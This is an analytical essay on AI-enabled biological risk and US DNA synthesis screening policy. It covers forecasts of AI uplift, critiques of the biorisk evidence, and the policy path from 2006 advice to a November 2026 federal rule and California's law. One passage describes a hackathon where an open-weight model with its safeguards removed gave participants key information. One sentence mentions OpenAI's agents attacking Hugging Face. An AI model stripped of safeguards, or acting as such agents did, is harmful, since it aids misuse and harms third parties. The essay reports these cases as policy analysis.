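Amodei's deadline passed in July 2026. That spring, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1, its level for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. If that judgement is right, Amodei's forecast was too, but he runs the company that made the judgement. The Active Site trial is more independent, and it found that models gave novices no significant advantage on its hardest measure. However, those models were from the beginning of Amodei's forecast window, and nobody has published a comparable trial with models from the end of it.

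OpenAI's forecast has a similar weakness. The company classified ChatGPT agent as High three months later, but as a precaution, so OpenAI correctly predicted its own decision, though not necessarily what the model could do.

The two clear failures were both numerical forecasts. One underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and the other overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical expert thought AI would need until at least 2030 to match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. The same forecasters expect 7% in a 2026 repeat, so Active Site's next results may show whether they have overcorrected.

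Vaguer statements are much harder to get wrong. Hausenloy spoke of "potentially" seeing an attack, so an attack would confirm his warning but a year without one wouldn't refute it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point is almost as hard to refute, since making a weapon could become far easier and still be very complicated. Peppin and colleagues' statement has held in the sense that nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. But biological attacks were extremely rare before chatbots too, so two years without a documented case are weak evidence.

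### Two critiques of the evidence

The open-weights claim in the table came from a hackathon in which Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues had participants question two versions of an open-weight model, one with its safeguards and one without. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. No comparison group used only the internet, so the researchers could not tell how much of this information participants would have found by searching.

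In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn attacked this kind of evidence in *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for restricting powerful open-weight models, and concluded that none was good evidence. The best were statements from Anthropic about tests that outsiders couldn't see. Most of the others led back to one experiment without a control group. 1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy had paid for almost all the weak papers, and accused it of funding research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

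Supporters of restrictions can reply that they were mainly worried about future models, and that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. This is a good reason to investigate before a release, but a demonstration without a comparison group still doesn't measure uplift.

The criticism of the evidence has held up, and researchers have largely acted on it. RAND's red-team study and the Active Site trial both had internet-only groups. The accusation about funding has held up poorly, because RAND, a major Open Philanthropy grantee, published its null result less than three months after the post. Some writers still cite sources for more than they show, though. The Bipartisan Commission's 2026 call for uplift trials, for example, cited a benchmark.

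Guerra's team confirmed that removing safeguards from open-weight models is cheap and easy, but what an attacker gains by doing so is disputed. Active Site's trial didn't test this directly because its volunteers used closed models, although turning off the safety classifiers brought it closer to a direct test.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024), a more formal critique by researchers from universities and industry, reviewed the published work on two dangers: chatbots that help with information and planning, and biological tools that help with design. Peppin and colleagues found the studies immature, often speculative and not transparent enough. In their view, the literature didn't show an immediate risk from the models of the time, and researchers needed better methods for judging later ones.

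CSIS's account of OpenAI's 2025 warnings amounts to one reply to Peppin and colleagues, that their evidence was already going out of date. The virology test suggests another, that they described the literature correctly but the literature had missed what existing models could do. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outscored the median virologist on the test, was already ten months old when they published. Laboratory results since then have been more favorable to their position.

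Both critiques are about how much AI changes the danger, so someone can agree with them and still want companies to check DNA orders. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, signed the June 2026 open letter calling for these checks.

### Twenty years of advice on DNA screening

DNA screening is the field's best example of advice that became a rule, but most of the organizations now promoting it did not originate the idea. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a December 2006 report in which the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening. The board also wanted federal funding to depend on using suppliers that met those standards.

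Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in 2010, asking companies to detect hazardous stretches of double-stranded DNA as short as 200 letters. Some commenters wanted an official database of sequences of concern, but HHS declined because nobody yet had objective criteria for building one.

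In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies were following the HHS guidance on screening DNA orders. It pointed out that a purchasing rule for federally funded researchers would give companies a strong incentive to comply. HHS started to review the guidance in 2018, let the review lapse and restarted it in 2020. The new version, released in October 2023, was still voluntary, but it added RNA and benchtop synthesis machines and cut the minimum length of sequence to be screened from 200 letters to 50.

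Some experts changed their advice. In 2010 Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins welcomed the voluntary guidance and argued against stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required DNA companies to obtain certification. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, objected that regulation should be federal and that state laws would create a patchwork. The bill failed without a floor vote.

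### From the 2023 order to the 2026 policy

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal research money. The resulting 2024 framework required federally funded researchers, starting on April 26, 2025, to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the screening rules. Companies only had to declare that they complied. The order had told NIST to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither had delivered when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

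The framework lasted a few months longer than the order. On May 5, 2025, Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it. He also asked for a strategy by November to extend screening beyond federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed screening again. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, urged Congress to write the requirement into law so that a new administration couldn't reverse it.

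Both deadlines passed, and people disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May order had rescinded the framework. Analysts for the California Legislature thought the order had not explicitly done so, and noted that Pennsylvania State University considered the framework paused. The government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. On October 2, 2026, Ram was still warning DNA companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* about the framework's stricter second stage, due 11 days later, and complaining that the promised instructions hadn't appeared.

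The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The new system, as NTI describes it, is much stricter than the old one. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 letters with NIST-verified software, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

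NIST will also maintain the official list of sequences of concern, which HHS declined to provide in 2010, and will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to enforce the policy.

Most early reactions were positive but qualified. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on a *Science* article, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as calling verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague and wished it applied to more than federally funded scientists. Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, since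 manufacturers don't have to buy them back or replace them.

The table gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary, with the 2023 version's standing disputed before the new policy |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Federal agencies | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Framework, 2024 | Federally funded researchers | Replaced in November 2026 |
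| Trump's order, May 2025 | Federal agencies | Framework replaced late, no binding extension to private buyers |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody directly | Its purchasing rule is now federal policy |
| S. 3741, January 2026 | All companies selling in the United States | Not passed |
| H.R. 10197, August 2026 | – | Not passed |
| California's AB 1864 | Companies operating or selling in California | Signed on September 30, 2026 |
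| National policy, November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Phasing in until October 2027 |

### The bills in Congress and the June letter

Only Congress can easily close the gap for private buyers nationwide. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have the Commerce Department require screening and, according to the legal-news site Mondaq, set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an article on a website of the think tank American Enterprise Institute, adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests. Hopkins reports that the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and the biotechnology company Ginkgo have endorsed screening legislation.

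PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that the House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31. This is probably the bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than Cotton's. Hopkins blames the slow progress mainly on gridlock, disputes over jurisdiction and tight budgets. A bill like this can die in committee even if no one opposes its contents.

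The June 2026 open letter was an attempt to overcome that inertia. Its main organizers were two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, as did executives from Twist and Ansa, the chair of the IGSC, and researchers who favour open models.

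The letter's signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening didn't depend on any particular view of AI. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* was less careful than the letter. Its headline made a claim about amateurs, although the letter had compared AI with trained virologists on written questions, and the article didn't mention that the signatories considered the evidence mixed.

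The letter is good evidence that its signatories agree about screening, but much weaker evidence that they agree about the danger from AI. DNA companies that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost, while AI developers would bear very little of it, as ChinaTalk notes. This doesn't make screening a bad idea, but an AI chief executive's signature would be stronger evidence of concern about AI if the rule restricted the company's own models.

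The signatories asked Congress to act in its current session. By November, NTI was aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so Congress will probably not act by the signatories' deadline.

### California goes first

California had tried before with AB 70, which the governor vetoed in 2021. According to LegiScan's *CA AB70*, the bill would have required DNA companies either to join the IGSC or to have the state health department verify their screening. A narrower law in 2022 covered purchasing by the state's public universities.

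AB 1864, a California bill by Assemblymember Marc Berman, passed its first committees by votes of 16–0 and 12–0 (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1864*, 2026). It became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). It appears to be the first American law to require DNA companies to screen orders regardless of who funds the research. It will probably take effect in January 2027, the usual date for California laws that don't set their own.

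The law has two weaknesses, at least in the version described in the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). First, it requires companies to follow the 2024 federal framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the governor signed the law. The bill as introduced also let companies follow regulations from the state health department, which would solve the problem if that option survived. Second, the civil penalty is at most $1,000. Companies would have to take that seriously if the state can charge it for every unlawful sale, but if it applies only once, ignoring the law would be cheaper than employing a reviewer.

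New York may follow. PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers* (2026) shows that a bill passed the state Assembly in March and went to the Senate. Gammack, who signed the June letter, praises California for acting but worries that companies will find a patchwork of state rules hard to administer and easy to avoid. The Maryland Tech Council made much the same argument in 2021 against a state bill. Five years later there is still no federal law, so the argument is now a better reason for Congress to hurry than for states to wait.

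### Who can claim credit

NTI, Johns Hopkins, the IGSC, several think tanks and two national commissions all wanted the government to require screening before it did. The government's own advisory board also wanted this in 2006. The November policy's resemblance to their advice doesn't alone show that any of them influenced it. ChinaTalk suggests a different influence, writing that the administration had largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity until incidents such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face made the risks of AI look less theoretical.

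The drafting history is better evidence of which advice was adopted. Epstein and colleagues report that many people who answered a government request in 2020 wanted companies to check stretches of 40 to 50 letters. The 2022 draft adopted 50. The April 2024 framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin source. In response to stakeholder objections, officials limited the September version to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, which meant fewer flagged orders.

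Outside groups also did practical work that the government hadn't done. The Johns Hopkins center kept a public list of suppliers that said they followed the 2024 framework, so that researchers could find them. Esvelt and two colleagues tested suppliers and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 had been willing to fill orders that the researchers thought should have caused concern. The IGSC called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories, and said its members had screened correctly. Better software can't fully resolve this dispute, because it is partly about whether a trusted customer should be able to get such an order.

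The fund Sentinel Bio has made its success easier to check by setting targets for 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, celebrate the November policy as a milestone for the fund's effort. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The starting point looks low. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it.

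Monrad and colleagues also say that recent technical advances have made some current methods inadequate, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less effective. Few organizations in the field have said as openly that they might downgrade their best-known recommendation.

### Why compute thresholds stalled

Biden's 2023 order led to the screening framework and required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Both measures lost their original legal basis in January 2025. Trump ordered a new version of the screening rules within four months, but the reporting threshold was never reinstated, and Pannu left it out of her recommendations to Congress that December.

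Cost doesn't explain the difference. A developer already knows roughly how much computing power it has used, so reporting it costs little, whereas screening requires software and trained reviewers and sometimes means losing sales. Whether an agency was named doesn't explain it either, because the Commerce Department was responsible for the reports and its standards institute, NIST, had a central role in screening.

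Industry consent explains more about which advice was adopted. A DNA company that screens its orders benefits when its competitors have to screen theirs, but an AI developer that reports its computing power doesn't benefit when its competitors have to do the same. Epstein and colleagues also describe three views of the risk from synthetic DNA. People who think the risk is low tend to see screening as largely for show. People who think it is moderate value screening because it protects the industry from liability, and those who fear a pandemic want it to be universal. People can therefore support screening without expecting a catastrophe, whereas a compute threshold mostly appeals to people who already worry about AI models.

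By 2023, companies had also been screening orders for well over a decade, and reviewers could say what a flagged order looked like. The compute threshold was new and a poor measure of danger, as the Johns Hopkins center partly acknowledged while supporting it. When the threshold disappeared, its supporters had other proposals they preferred.

Large DNA companies had agreed on a protocol by 2009, but federally funded buyers are only now getting an enforceable requirement. The policy succeeded where a president could impose it through grant conditions. Much of the industry supports extending the requirement to private buyers, but that needs a law, and Congress hasn't passed one.

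A named agency will matter more from now on because somebody has to verify the software, maintain the list and test the suppliers. The policy gives those jobs to NIST "subject to the availability of funding". NIST was given some of the same work under the 2023 order but didn't finish it before the order ended. If NIST doesn't get the funding, suppliers could reach October 2027 without a verified system to use.
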